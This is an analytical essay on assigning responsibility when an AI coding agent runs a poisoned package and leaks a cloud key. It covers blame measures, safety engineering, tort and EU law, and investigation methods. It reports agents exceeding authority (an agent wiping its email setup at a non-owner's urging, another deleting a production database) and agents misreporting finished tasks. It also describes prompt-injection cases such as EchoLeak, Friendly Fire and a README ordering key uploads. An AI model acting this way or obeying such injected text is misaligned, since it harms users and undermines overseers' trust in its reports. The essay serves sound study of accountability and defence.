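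Researchers also use the Shapley value to divide blame, as *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) points out that this may assign the most blame to whichever participant contributes most to a shared task, though people often judge blame differently. An agent that handles nearly all of a company's installations will be involved in nearly all of its thefts, however careful it is. The method suits companies that have agreed beforehand how to split a bill, but it cannot establish whether the split is deserved.

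### Attackers who adapt and agents that are alike

The calculation multiplies its factors as if each could change without affecting the rest, which is unlikely when there are attackers. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) points out that a persistent attacker may need to succeed only once and may be able to tailor attacks to a particular defence. The decoy in *Friendly Fire* was an attack of this kind.

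If the company's agents learn to refuse 55% of malicious packages, the harm should fall from 1.8 to 0.9 a year. It would return to 1.8 if attackers published twice as many packages, or if they improved the disguise until the agents again ran 90% of them. Attackers might instead give up and look for easier victims, in which case the harm would fall by more than the calculation predicts. Some defences, such as storing a key elsewhere, leave attackers less room to adapt, because a better disguise can get a script past a suspicious agent but can't help it find the key.

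The other complication is that copies of an agent tend to fail together. Suppose instead that the year's 10,000 installations were independent, each with the same small chance of causing harm, and that the average was 1.8 harms a year. About one year in six would have no harms, and a year with ten or more would come about once in 50,000 years.

Now suppose that an attacker poisons one popular package every ten years on average, and 100 identical agents in identical sandboxes all encounter it on the same day. With a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, all of them run the script and it escapes every sandbox. Otherwise, no harm occurs. The average is still 0.1 × 0.18 × 100 = 1.8 harms a year, but more than 98% of years would now be free of harm, and roughly one year in 56 would have 100 thefts. A company that can recover from two stolen keys may not survive the theft of a hundred, and it would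 learn almost nothing about its risk from several years without harm.

Adding checks helps less if they share a weakness. Leveson (2026) notes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that failures with a common cause can defeat redundancy. If a second copy of the same model reviews each installation, whatever fooled the first copy will probably fool it too. Even a different model may not be an independent check, since the decoy built for Claude Code in *Friendly Fire* also worked on Codex.

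This extra danger is hard to assign to either the agent or its environment, because each agent is as careful as before and each sandbox is as secure. The danger comes from using the same combination of agent and sandbox a hundred times, and the company could reduce it by varying the agents or delaying new package versions on some machines.

### Systems safety

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, rejects much of this arithmetic. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain that combining separate failure probabilities works only if the parts behave independently and act the same alone as together. They cite an aircraft battery maker that calculated a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The malfunction also cut power to the system that was supposed to remove the resulting smoke from the aircraft.

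Their alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. It assumes that accidents can result from interactions between parts that all work as specified. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs, sensors produced a brief false touchdown signal. The software responded correctly by shutting off the engines, 40 metres above the surface. Dana's theft was similar. The sandbox permitted what its settings allowed, pip ran the install script as designed, and the agent did what Dana asked.

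STPA defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss when combined with "a particular set of worst-case environmental conditions". A nuclear plant's designers cannot control the wind, so they treat any release of radioactive material as a hazard, even though the wind might carry it away from the city. For Dana's laptop, the hazard might be that unchecked code runs where it can read a live key and reach the internet. In the worst case the code is malicious, and the hazard exists however rare malicious packages are.

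The analysis has four steps, which for Dana's laptop might go as follows:

1. Name the losses and hazards. The loss is the stolen key, and the hazard is the one just described.
2. Map who controls what, and what feedback they receive. Dana instructs the agent, the agent instructs pip, and pip reports only that the installation succeeded.
3. Find the control actions that could be unsafe. The agent might request an installation while a live key is within reach, or Dana might approve network access without knowing which program will use it.
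4. Work out why someone might take those actions. The agent may lack feedback about what the script does, may disregard a warning, or may want the key to leak.

STPA treats all three explanations in the last step alike because it does not distinguish intentional from unintentional causes. It therefore does not require assuming that the model is benign.

Leveson and Thomas advise designers to draw a system's boundary around whatever they can partly control, so the line between an agent and its environment depends on who is drawing it. A model developer can change the model but not its customers' laptops, so it should assume that some of those laptops will be badly configured. Dana's employer should assume that the model will sometimes behave badly, because it can move its keys but cannot retrain the model. Both can prepare for these failures without first agreeing on what percentage of a harm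 to assign to each.

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Leveson refuses to rank causes: "Blame is not an engineering concept; it is a legal or moral one." Investigators looking for someone to blame often stop once they find a suitable person, which leaves the deeper causes in place. Whom they blame also tends to reflect their own position. In studies Leveson cites, senior people were more inclined to blame workers, and junior people to blame the organisation. If the pattern carries over to AI, developers will tend to blame the environment and customers the model. Leveson follows the safety researcher William Haddon in choosing remedies by their effect. She recommends that engineers start with factors that they control well, that are easy to change, and that would prevent many kinds of loss if changed. For Dana's employer, moving the key meets all three conditions, however much its location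 contributed to the theft.

Doshi and colleagues applied STPA to an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. Their example involves no attacker. The user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, the agent moves a conflicting work meeting, and its email to the user's coworkers reveals the reason. From this hazard, they derived rules that software outside the agent can enforce, such as a ban on emails containing information that should be kept private from the recipient. They then built a formal model of the system and had a program search every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The program quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the rules still let the agent reschedule meetings and notify people.

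That result applies to the formal model, which assumes every piece of data is correctly labeled. Doshi and colleagues have not yet tested the rules on a working agent. They also consider only agents with one narrow task, because precise safety requirements are hard to state for a general-purpose agent like Dana's.

STPA does not account for probability, which is a drawback because a company with a limited budget has good reason to care whether one package in a thousand is malicious or one in a million. A safe design also doesn't settle how to judge the model. The reason for an unsafe action still matters for predicting the next one, even when it doesn't change the best remedy.

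### Records an investigator needs

Investigators often lack the evidence they need to find that reason. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) adapt methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields, and describe a chain that leads to an incident. System factors make an agent prone to incidents, contextual factors set one off, and cognitive errors are the flaws in the agent's behaviour that come just before it. They use "cognitive" to mean only that an agent overlooked, misunderstood, misjudged or wrongly carried out something, without assuming that it has a human-like mind.

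| Kind of factor | What it includes | Possibilities in Dana's case | Useful records |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training data and feedback, learning methods, standing instructions, the harness | Training that rewarded quick set-ups | Model version, change logs, harness code |
| Contextual | The task, the tools, the available information | A poisoned package, a readable key | Package version and script, permissions, the state of files before and after |
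| Cognitive | Errors of observation, understanding, decision or execution | Never opening setup.py, or reading a warning and dismissing it | Prompts, files read, written reasoning, actions |

Ezell and colleagues sort the evidence into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. An investigator would need the tool information, above all a copy of the package version that pip installed, to explain how Dana's key leaked. The activity log would be needed to learn whether the agent had ignored a warning.

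The categories can overlap. For example, a reward used in training is part of the system, but it also encodes a goal that comes from the task. Ezell and colleagues advise putting such a factor in whichever category best suggests a remedy. This is sensible for repairs, but the framework is less suited to judging intentions. It classifies choosing the wrong goal as an error of decision-making, so a model that wanted the key to leak would be in the same category as one that lost track of its task.

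Ezell and colleagues examined EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, as a case study. Researchers had found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. From what Microsoft and the researchers published, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Mistaking them would be a failure to notice danger, while knowingly obeying them would be at least reckless.

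The model's written reasoning might help decide between them, although Ezell and colleagues caution that such reasoning does not always reflect what produced the action. Investigators may therefore have to run the incident again, which they can do only if someone has kept the same model version, settings and surroundings. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI let some approved customers choose to have nothing stored. If Dana's employer had such an agreement and noticed the theft a month later, the developer would have no log to show whether the agent had ever received a warning.

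## Who answers for the harm

Even if no log shows what Dana's agent had read, someone has to bear the loss. Suppose her employer sells photo prints, and the stolen key opens the storage where it keeps customers' pictures. The attacker copies the pictures, then deletes them. A customer who has lost his family photographs wants compensation. The attacker owes it, but is anonymous and probably abroad, so the customer will turn to people he can find: Dana, her employer, the vendor of the harness or the developer of the model.

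Someone who is harmed can't sue the agent, which owns nothing and is not a legal person. The agent's conduct matters in court only as evidence about the people who built and used it.

### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the customer must show that a defendant owed him a duty of care, fell short of it, and thereby caused him damage. The standard is what a reasonable person would have done, so good intentions are no defence. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand put the standard as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

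B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

Whether the agent should have read setup.py depends on whether P × L exceeds the burden of checking. If the chance of theft without a warning is one in ten thousand, as before, and a stolen key costs $50,000 on average, P × L is $5. This assumes that reading the script would always expose a theft. Reading it might use 10 cents of computing. If the check also raised a false alarm on one harmless package in twenty, and each alarm wasted $20 of Dana's time, that would add $1. The burden is then $1.10, so skipping the check is negligent even though nothing looked wrong. If a stolen key cost only $5,000, P × L would be 50 cents and skipping the check would be reasonable. After the README warning, with the chance of theft at 0.3, P × L is at least $1,500, far more than the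 check costs.

A defendant might reply that most programmers install packages without reading them. Courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but they can still find it negligent. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand's court held the owners of two tugs liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tug owners supplied radios at the time. An agent can read a script with far less time and effort than a person, so courts may come to expect companies that run agents to check packages before installing them, even if they never expected this of programmers.

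The formula applies to each defendant separately, so all of them may have been negligent, or none. The vendor could have built the check into the harness or hidden key files from commands. The employer could have issued a key that expired within an hour. Dana could have asked what she was approving.

### When someone else did the wrong

An employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. Lawyers call this respondeat superior. The company has to compensate the customer if Dana was negligent while working for it, but probably doesn't if she wanted the invoicing program for a private sideline.

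The rule is harder to extend to the agent, because it makes an employer liable for an employee's legal wrong, and software cannot commit one. Courts also tend to excuse an employer whose employee acted purely for his own ends. Applied to AI without changes, that exception would excuse the company in the worst case, where the model leaked the key intentionally.

Under criminal law's doctrine of the innocent agent, someone who uses an unknowing person to commit a crime is as guilty as if he had done it himself. An example is a poisoner who has an unsuspecting servant carry the cup. The attacker used Dana and her agent in much this way, so he is guilty of the theft although he never touched her laptop. A servant who noticed the poison and delivered the cup anyway would be guilty too, but a court cannot convict a model, even one that detected the attack. If a model does damage with no attacker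 involved, there may be no criminal. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the main American hacking law requires proof of intent. In the same article, the law professor Gabriel Weil warns that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, yet nobody would be answerable under current law.

Every defendant in the customer's case would blame the attacker. A third party's deliberate wrongdoing can break the chain of causation, which frees an earlier careless person from liability even though the harm would not have happened without their carelessness. Courts make an exception for wrongdoing that the defendant had a duty to guard against. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left a client's house unlocked while he went to buy wallpaper, and a thief took her jewellery. The decorator had to pay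 because the purpose of locking the door was to keep thieves out.

People keep keys out of a sandbox because attackers might steal them. Blaming the attacker would therefore do little to excuse the vendor if it had advertised a sandbox that hid key files but a bug had left them readable, or the employer if it had left a permanent key on a laptop. Dana could blame the attacker more convincingly, because she approved what looked like a routine installation of an honest author's package.

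### Risky agents without intentions

Many legal rules depend on what a defendant intended, which could protect people who act through software from liability. Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose two familiar remedies in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. A court can presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it can ignore intention and measure conduct against an objective standard, usually reasonable care. Either way, the duties fall on the people and companies that design, train, host or deploy the program.

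Ayres and Balkin argue that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not lower anyone's duty of care. If a human contractor would have had to check packages before installing them next to a live key, Dana's employer has to make sure its agents do so. A company can also be liable for poor training or supervision, or for hosting a program it should have known was dangerous. Each company's duty depends on its role. The developer would answer for training that taught the model to ignore warnings, and the harness vendor for unsafe default settings.

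They defend objective standards by looking at why the law sometimes requires proof of a guilty mind. In free-speech cases, for example, this requirement protects people who would otherwise keep quiet for fear of being sued over an honest mistake. A program has no liberty to protect and cannot be intimidated, but the companies behind it can be. A vendor that had to pay for the harm from every poisoned package might stop offering agents that install software. A standard of reasonable care reduces this danger because a vendor that takes sensible precautions is not liable.

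The presumption of intention is less convincing. After the README warning, theft was a foreseeable result of installing *ledgerparse*, so a court would presume that the agent intended it, when in fact the agent was only reckless. This is harmless as a legal fiction for deciding who pays, but a developer who took the finding literally would look for a malicious goal when the fault was a disregard for warnings. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes an approach that would keep closer to the evidence. It lists factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, and draws on experiments about how persistently agents pursue goals. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the paper separates attribution, meaning how the law assigns intent and responsibility, from the question of whether the system is a legal person.

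Victims may also get no compensation if everyone took reasonable care. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* questions whether negligence is adequate when no amount of care can remove the risk to outsiders. If everyone in Dana's story had been careful, the customer would bear the whole loss. A draft bill by the American congresswoman Lori Trahan would make developers liable for harm even when they took reasonable care. A narrower rival bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy covers developers that fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills.

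### California and the European Union

California Civil Code section 1714.46 (Assembly Bill 316), in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They may still dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that others were at fault.

The defendants therefore could not avoid liability by arguing that the model acted on its own, even in the version where the leak was the model's goal. They could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack, or that the employer should have moved the key. The customer would still have to prove negligence or some other ground for liability, because the statute removes a defence without creating a new duty. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

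The California bill may also have little practical effect. An analysis for the state senate, Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), found no defendant who had successfully used the defence it bars. In the best-known attempt, Air Canada described its chatbot as a "separate legal entity" after the chatbot promised a passenger a discount that did not exist, but a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay. Business groups feared that the bill would exclude evidence about how an AI system had contributed to a harm, and lawmakers amended it to make clear that such evidence remains admissible.

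The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not negligent, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December to pass the necessary national laws, and some will be late. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

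Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability to the injured person is not reduced when a third party's act also contributed to the damage. According to the directive's recitals, or introductory notes, this includes an attacker who exploits a security weakness. If Dana's agent was defective, its manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the customer by blaming the attacker, although national law may let it recover money from others later.

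The dispute would therefore be about whether the agent was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. The manufacturer could argue that the agent did what careful programmers do and that *ledgerparse* was not part of its product. The recitals support the second point, because under them a manufacturer does not become responsible for a component merely by making it technically possible to add one. The customer could reply that a coding agent is made to be used with packages, and that courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products on it. A bug in an advertised sandbox would make the customer's case much easier.

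The customer would not have to show what the model intended, and he might not need the missing log. A court must presume a defect if the defendant withholds relevant evidence that it has. A vendor that routinely deletes its logs after a month no longer has them, so this presumption might not apply. But the court must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the customer shows that a defect is likely.

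The directive compensates only certain kinds of damage. It covers the destruction of data that are not used for professional purposes, so the customer could claim for his deleted photographs unless a free backup exists, though the manufacturer might object that Dana's employer was using them in its business. The customer could not claim merely because the attacker had copied the photographs, since the directive excludes leaks and purely financial losses. Dana's employer could claim nothing, because only natural persons can. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, describes an April 2026 incident in which a coding agent found a cloud credential in an unrelated file and deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. A company in that position would have to rely on its contract or on national law.

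A separate European directive on AI liability might have filled some of these gaps. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the European Parliament split over reviving it, with Socialists and Greens in favour and the centre-right opposed.

Setting the legal approaches side by side shows how little the model's aims affect most of them.

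| Approach | Original story | Agent ignored the README warning | Model wanted the key to leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Vendor, employer or Dana, if a cheap precaution was missing | A stronger case against the vendor or developer | Developer or employer, if they should have foreseen or tested for it |
| Innocent agent | Attacker | Attacker | Attacker |
| Ayres and Balkin | Whoever failed to take reasonable care in building or using the agent | The same people, with theft presumed to be intended | The same people, with theft presumed to be intended |
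| EU directive | The agent's manufacturer, if people could expect a safer agent | The manufacturer, more probably | The manufacturer, almost certainly |

### Harm that nobody deserves blame for

A court can order a company to pay for harm without deciding that anyone behaved badly, but philosophers have asked whether anyone is to blame when a learning machine does harm. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine only as far as they can predict and control it. The makers of a learning machine lose some of that control because its behaviour depends on what it has learned. The machine cannot bear responsibility either, so in some cases nobody is responsible.

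Dana's original story has no such gap, since the attacker deserves the blame. The argument better fits ROME, the model that opened a tunnel and mined cryptocurrency during training without being asked. Many people would reply that developers know training produces surprises and choose to go ahead. Similarly, according to the recitals of the EU directive, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

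Matthias could answer that this establishes who should pay, not who did wrong. A developer who tested a model thoroughly and was still surprised may have done nothing wrong. That seems right, so some harms from AI, like many accidents, will be nobody's fault. Victims can accept this if someone is obliged to compensate them.

People harmed by an AI agent are worse off if nobody can be found to answer for the harm. In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan observes that law has recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years, among them corporations and Hindu idols. All of them acted through human officeholders whom a court could question, prosecute or replace. An AI agent may have no such human behind it. Rajagopalan concludes that making agents legal persons would not solve the problem.

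### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson gave the name "many hands" to the difficulty of saying who is responsible for a government decision when many officials contribute to it. The theft in Dana's case also had many contributors. The package's author lost control of his account, the index distributed the new version, pip ran it, the harness left the key readable, and the employer had issued that key. The people behind each step could truthfully say that they had done nothing unusual.

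Agents that delegate will make it harder to establish who is responsible for a harm. In Farrar's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (2026), Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center says that one agent may distribute a task across thousands of others, and that no human can then easily reconstruct who decided what.

Joint and several liability, which the EU directive adopts, is a partial answer. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can collect the full amount from any of them, and the companies divide the cost among themselves afterwards. The victim then doesn't have to wait for someone to work out each company's share, even when the causes interact and there is no natural way to divide responsibility. The drawback is that the victim will probably pursue the richest company, which may not be the most careless.

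Weinstock and two colleagues propose classifying AI systems the way medieval English law classified dogs, foxes and wolves, by how dangerous they are and whether an owner can answer for them. Dana's agent would probably count as a dangerous dog with an owner. Their approach identifies someone to hold responsible before anything goes wrong, but it doesn't settle whether the owner should be Dana, her employer or the vendor.

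### The user who clicked "approve"

Dana is the easiest person to blame because the record shows that she agreed to network access. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human can take the blame and so protect the technology's reputation, despite having had little control over the technology. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to take over in a confusing situation.

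Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that "users can check for themselves". The same reasoning would help Dana even more, because an install script is harder to check than a search summary.

Still, users sometimes deserve the blame they get. If the harness had shown Dana the README warning and she had clicked through it, she would have known about the risk and been able to stop. An approval should count against a user only to the extent that she had the information and time to refuse. In the original story, Dana could have refused, but she knew of no reason to. If the AI Now Institute is right about how little human approval helps, many approvals are like hers.

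### Moral luck

Suppose two companies run identical agents with identical settings, and each agent installs an unfamiliar package without reading it. One package is harmless and the other steals a key. By Chockler and Halpern's measure, both agents have the same degree of blame, but only one company will face angry customers, an investigation and a lawsuit.

Philosophers use the term "moral luck" for cases where we judge people partly by things they don't control. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel introduced the term in the 1970s. Nagel considered a driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked and kills a child who runs into the road. Another driver, just as negligent, meets no child and gets home safely. Most of us believe people are to blame only for what they control, and neither driver controls where children run, yet we judge the first driver far more harshly.

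Some philosophers reply that we mistakenly think worse of the unlucky person because a bad outcome is usually evidence of carelessness. This reply cannot justify treating the two agents differently, because we already know that they behaved identically. Another reply is that owing something is different from being at fault. The unlucky company has a victim to compensate and the lucky one does not, so it is reasonable for only one of them to pay. Williams adds that a driver who blamelessly killed a child and felt no special regret would seem to lack something.

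The distinction between paying and being at fault works well for companies, but it doesn't justify a developer treating the two agents differently, because they have the same habit. If reading the script was worth the effort, the company that escaped harm should change its settings too, though without an incident it may never learn that it needs to.

### What vendors place out of scope

Before any lawsuit, a vendor uses its security disclosure policy to set out which kinds of flaw it wants researchers to report and commits to addressing. Any other flaw is out of scope, however much damage it can do.

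The *Friendly Fire* attack got coding agents to run a malicious program during a security review. The researchers who reported it said it fell outside the disclosure policies of both Anthropic and OpenAI. They informed both companies anyway and offered to help verify the finding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, which quotes no reply from either company. Anthropic did act on the attack that made Claude Cowork upload users' files, where the gap was in network rules that Anthropic had written itself.

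Vendors can also make scope depend on the user's consent. When a user first opens a folder in Claude Code, the program asks whether she trusts the files in it. If a vendor's policy treats a "yes" as accepting whatever the code in that folder does, an attack from a trusted folder counts as a consequence of the user's choice and not as a flaw in the product.

Such a rule is defensible because programmers open folders to run what is in them, and no vendor can inspect every project. Without some limit, every malicious program that a user chose to run would count as the vendor's failure. But the rule works badly when the user wants the agent to find out whether the code is safe. She cannot sensibly declare that she trusts a library before the review meant to tell her whether she should. The trust question also covers everything in the folder, including files that nobody has read.

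Outside experts disagree about how much of the fault lies in the product. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI agrees with the AI Now Institute that the underlying weakness is in the design of language models, but does not accept its conclusion that agents are unfit for defensive work. He attributes the danger to a common set-up in which an agent reads untrusted data and has permission to run commands on a sensitive machine, with only a classifier to prevent harm. That would place more of the responsibility on whoever chose the set-up, which is the vendor in the case of default settings.

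Mahammadli also says that more advanced models sometimes noticed inconsistencies in the attack and ran the program anyway. If so, those runs were closer to recklessness than to an honest mistake. A vendor whose policy puts the whole attack out of scope has no reason under that policy to find out whether a run was reckless or mistaken.

A scope rule states what a company will fix, and it doesn't bind a court. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer cannot limit its liability to an injured person by contract, and a warning does not make a defective product safe. Vendors and other companies have more freedom to decide who bears losses that the directive doesn't cover. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase told customers in October 2026 that they would bear the losses if they gave an AI agent their banking credentials.

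### Investigations without blame

After a failure, engineers at many software companies write a blameless postmortem, a report meant to describe what happened and what to change without accusing anyone. Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) recommends assuming that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. People who expect punishment hide their mistakes, and then nobody can fix the causes.

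This is good advice for Dana. If she expects to lose her job for clicking "approve", she may not mention that she hadn't read the request. But when engineers apply the same advice to the agent, they adopt the benign-model assumption without arguing for it, and may never examine whether the model disregarded a warning.

Investigators also have less reason to extend this courtesy to the agent. The harness records the agent's actions, so investigators depend less on what it discloses. They can avoid blaming the people involved and still investigate the model's dispositions, as long as they treat a bad disposition as a fault to repair.

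Governments may make blamelessness harder to maintain. Stanciuc reports that in October 2026 a White House group told AI companies to report incidents with their models and repair any harm, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Prompt reporting helps everyone, but a company that expects punishment has a reason to describe an incident as narrowly as it can.

### An agent that took orders from the wrong person

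An experiment from February 2026 shows how quickly these questions arise in ordinary use. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran six agents on isolated machines with email accounts, persistent memory and unrestricted command access. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and could change its permissions. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

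In one case a researcher named Natalie, who did not own the agent Ash, told it a fictional password and asked it to keep the secret. When Ash revealed that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After she pressed it, Ash offered the "nuclear" option of resetting its whole email setup. It asked her to confirm twice, then did so and lost access to its mail.

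Ash had asked for approval, but from someone with no authority to give it. Natalie requested the damage, the owner had given the agent broad powers but no deletion tool, and the model's provider had trained it to accommodate whoever was speaking. Ash was apparently trying to protect a secret and not acting out of malice, but it misjudged whose wishes counted.

Other agents gave sensitive information to people other than their owners, or carried out destructive commands. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the machine's state showed it had not. This matters for any accountability system that relies on agents' own reports, because an owner who reads only the agent's summary may believe that confidential data is gone while others can still retrieve it.

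Shapira and colleagues leave open who should answer for such harms. They use "responsibility" only to mean the accountability of people and institutions, and say that both the provider's training and the owner's instructions shape the agent's behaviour. Their study shows that these failures can happen, but it was not designed to measure how often. They also ignored the security advice for OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents. OpenClaw is not meant to be shared by people who may not trust each other. Ordinary owners ignore such advice too, but a court might well find them negligent for doing so.

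### Finding the owner

In that experiment everyone knew who owned each agent, but a stranger harmed by an agent on the internet usually doesn't know who owns it. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, explain that the victim and the company providing the model each hold part of the evidence. The victim sees the agent's actions but not which company's model it uses or whose account pays for it. The company has logs that identify the account but does not know which of its many sessions did the damage.

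Dana's employer would meet this problem if the attacker sent an agent of his own to search the stolen storage. The employer would see unfamiliar requests and little else. Chocron and colleagues propose the following procedure:

1. An authorised body, such as the police, places a distinctive marker where the agent will read it, for instance an unusual reference code in a file.
2. It notes when the agent reads the marker.
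3. It asks the model's vendor to search its logs for the marker within that short period.
4. The vendor finds the matching session and the account behind it.

In tests where the operator was not trying to hide, the marker identified the right session almost every time. But a criminal could use software between the agent and the model to rewrite incoming text and remove odd codes. To counter this, Chocron and colleagues build the marker out of information the agent needs, such as a web page's particular combination of subject and layout, so that removing it would also spoil the agent's work.

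The procedure works only while the agent is still active. The script that stole Dana's key finished in seconds and used no model, so there was nothing to mark. The procedure also requires a vendor that keeps logs and cooperates, so it doesn't work against criminals who run a model on their own computers.

When the procedure succeeds, it identifies an account whose owner may be innocent. If hostile text on a web page had taken over the owner's browsing agent and sent it to search the storage, the owner would also be a victim of the attack. The vendor could warn the owner and stop the agent, but whether the owner had to compensate anyone would depend on how carefully they had set up the agent.

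## Testing whether the agent's intentions contributed

A court can often decide who pays for a stolen key without knowing what the model intended, but a developer needs to know this to repair the model. A single transcript rarely settles the question, so investigators restart the model from a point in the recorded run, change one thing in the record, and see whether the model repeats the action. Anthropic used this method, called transcript resampling, after its models broke into outside systems in 2026. Because a model's output varies by chance, investigators need to run each version of the record many times.

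### What each explanation predicts

Consider the version of Dana's story in which the README tells coding agents to upload her cloud key to a certain address so that the package can verify her licence. Her agent uploads the key, and the address turns out to belong to a thief. At least four explanations fit the transcript:

- Knowing harm: the agent realised that a stranger would get the key.
- Honest false belief: it thought the address belonged to a licence server.
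- Carelessness: it never considered who ran the address.
- Redirection: it took the README's sentence as an order and obeyed, whatever Dana wanted.

Investigators could delete the sentence. They could state plainly in Dana's request that the address belongs to a stranger and that the key opens her employer's storage. They could put a short notice in the key's folder saying that the key must not leave the company. Or they could give the agent a tool for pausing the work to ask Dana, and tell the agent that leaving the task unfinished is acceptable.

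| Explanation | Delete the sentence | State the truth plainly | Add a notice beside the key | Offer a way to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing harm | Uploads continue if the agent wants the leak and knows another address | Uploads continue | Uploads continue, perhaps with attempts to hide them | The agent ignores the offer |
| Honest false belief | Uploads stop | Uploads stop | Uploads become rarer, because the agent checks or asks | Little change, because the agent sees nothing to ask about |
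| Carelessness | Uploads stop, but similar errors appear in other projects | Uploads mostly stop | Little change if the notice is easy to overlook | Uploads become rarer if the offer makes the agent reconsider |
| Redirection by injected text | Uploads stop | Uploads continue in many runs, because the order is still there | Uploads continue in many runs | The agent ignores the offer while the order is there |

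Deleting the sentence can't distinguish between three of the four explanations, because they predict the same result. The test can also miss an intention to leak the key, since an agent that wanted the leak but knew no other address would also stop once the sentence was deleted.

Stating the truth should stop honestly mistaken agents and most careless ones, since the careless ones no longer have to check for themselves. The notice helps separate the two because an agent with a belief about the address has a reason to reconsider when it finds contrary evidence, while an agent that never thought about the address can easily read past the notice. Knowing harm and redirection look alike in every column except the one for deletion. An investigator therefore has to make several changes and compare the whole pattern of results.

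Some agents don't fit neatly into any one row. An agent that mentions the notice in its reasoning and uploads the key anyway is at least reckless. Another might accept the leak only because the program needs the upload to work. It would stop uploading the key if the program ran without the upload, which is the kind of change that Ward and colleagues' behavioural test of intention calls for.

### Reading the counts

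Suppose investigators restart Dana's agent 50 times with the original README, and it uploads the key in 35 runs. They delete the sentence and restart it another 50 times, and it uploads the key in 12. These invented counts give rates of 70% and 24%, a difference of 46 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to move that difference, is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 50 + 0.24 × 0.76 / 50) ≈ 0.089

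A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the measured gap, from 29 to 63 points. If the sentence had no effect, a gap this large would occur by chance only about four times in a million, so the sentence clearly affected what the agent did.

We can also use the counts to estimate how often the sentence was a but-for cause of the harm. Without the sentence, about 24 runs in 100 end in an upload. Even if all of those would have ended the same way with the sentence present, it was necessary in at least 46 of the 70 harmful runs, or about two-thirds, give or take sampling error. Nobody can tell whether the run that lost Dana's key was one of them.

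The result doesn't explain why the sentence mattered, since belief, carelessness and redirection all predict a drop. Something else in the record or the model must account for the 12 remaining uploads, and an investigator may learn more from those transcripts than from the original 35. With only 50 runs, the true upload rate after the edit could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 37%.

As a control, investigators should also try deleting a harmless sentence of similar length instead, since deleting any sentence makes the README shorter. If the uploads stay near 35, the content of the original sentence probably mattered. But all these runs start from a single incident, so even ten thousand of them would not show how the agent behaves in other projects.

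### Model forensics

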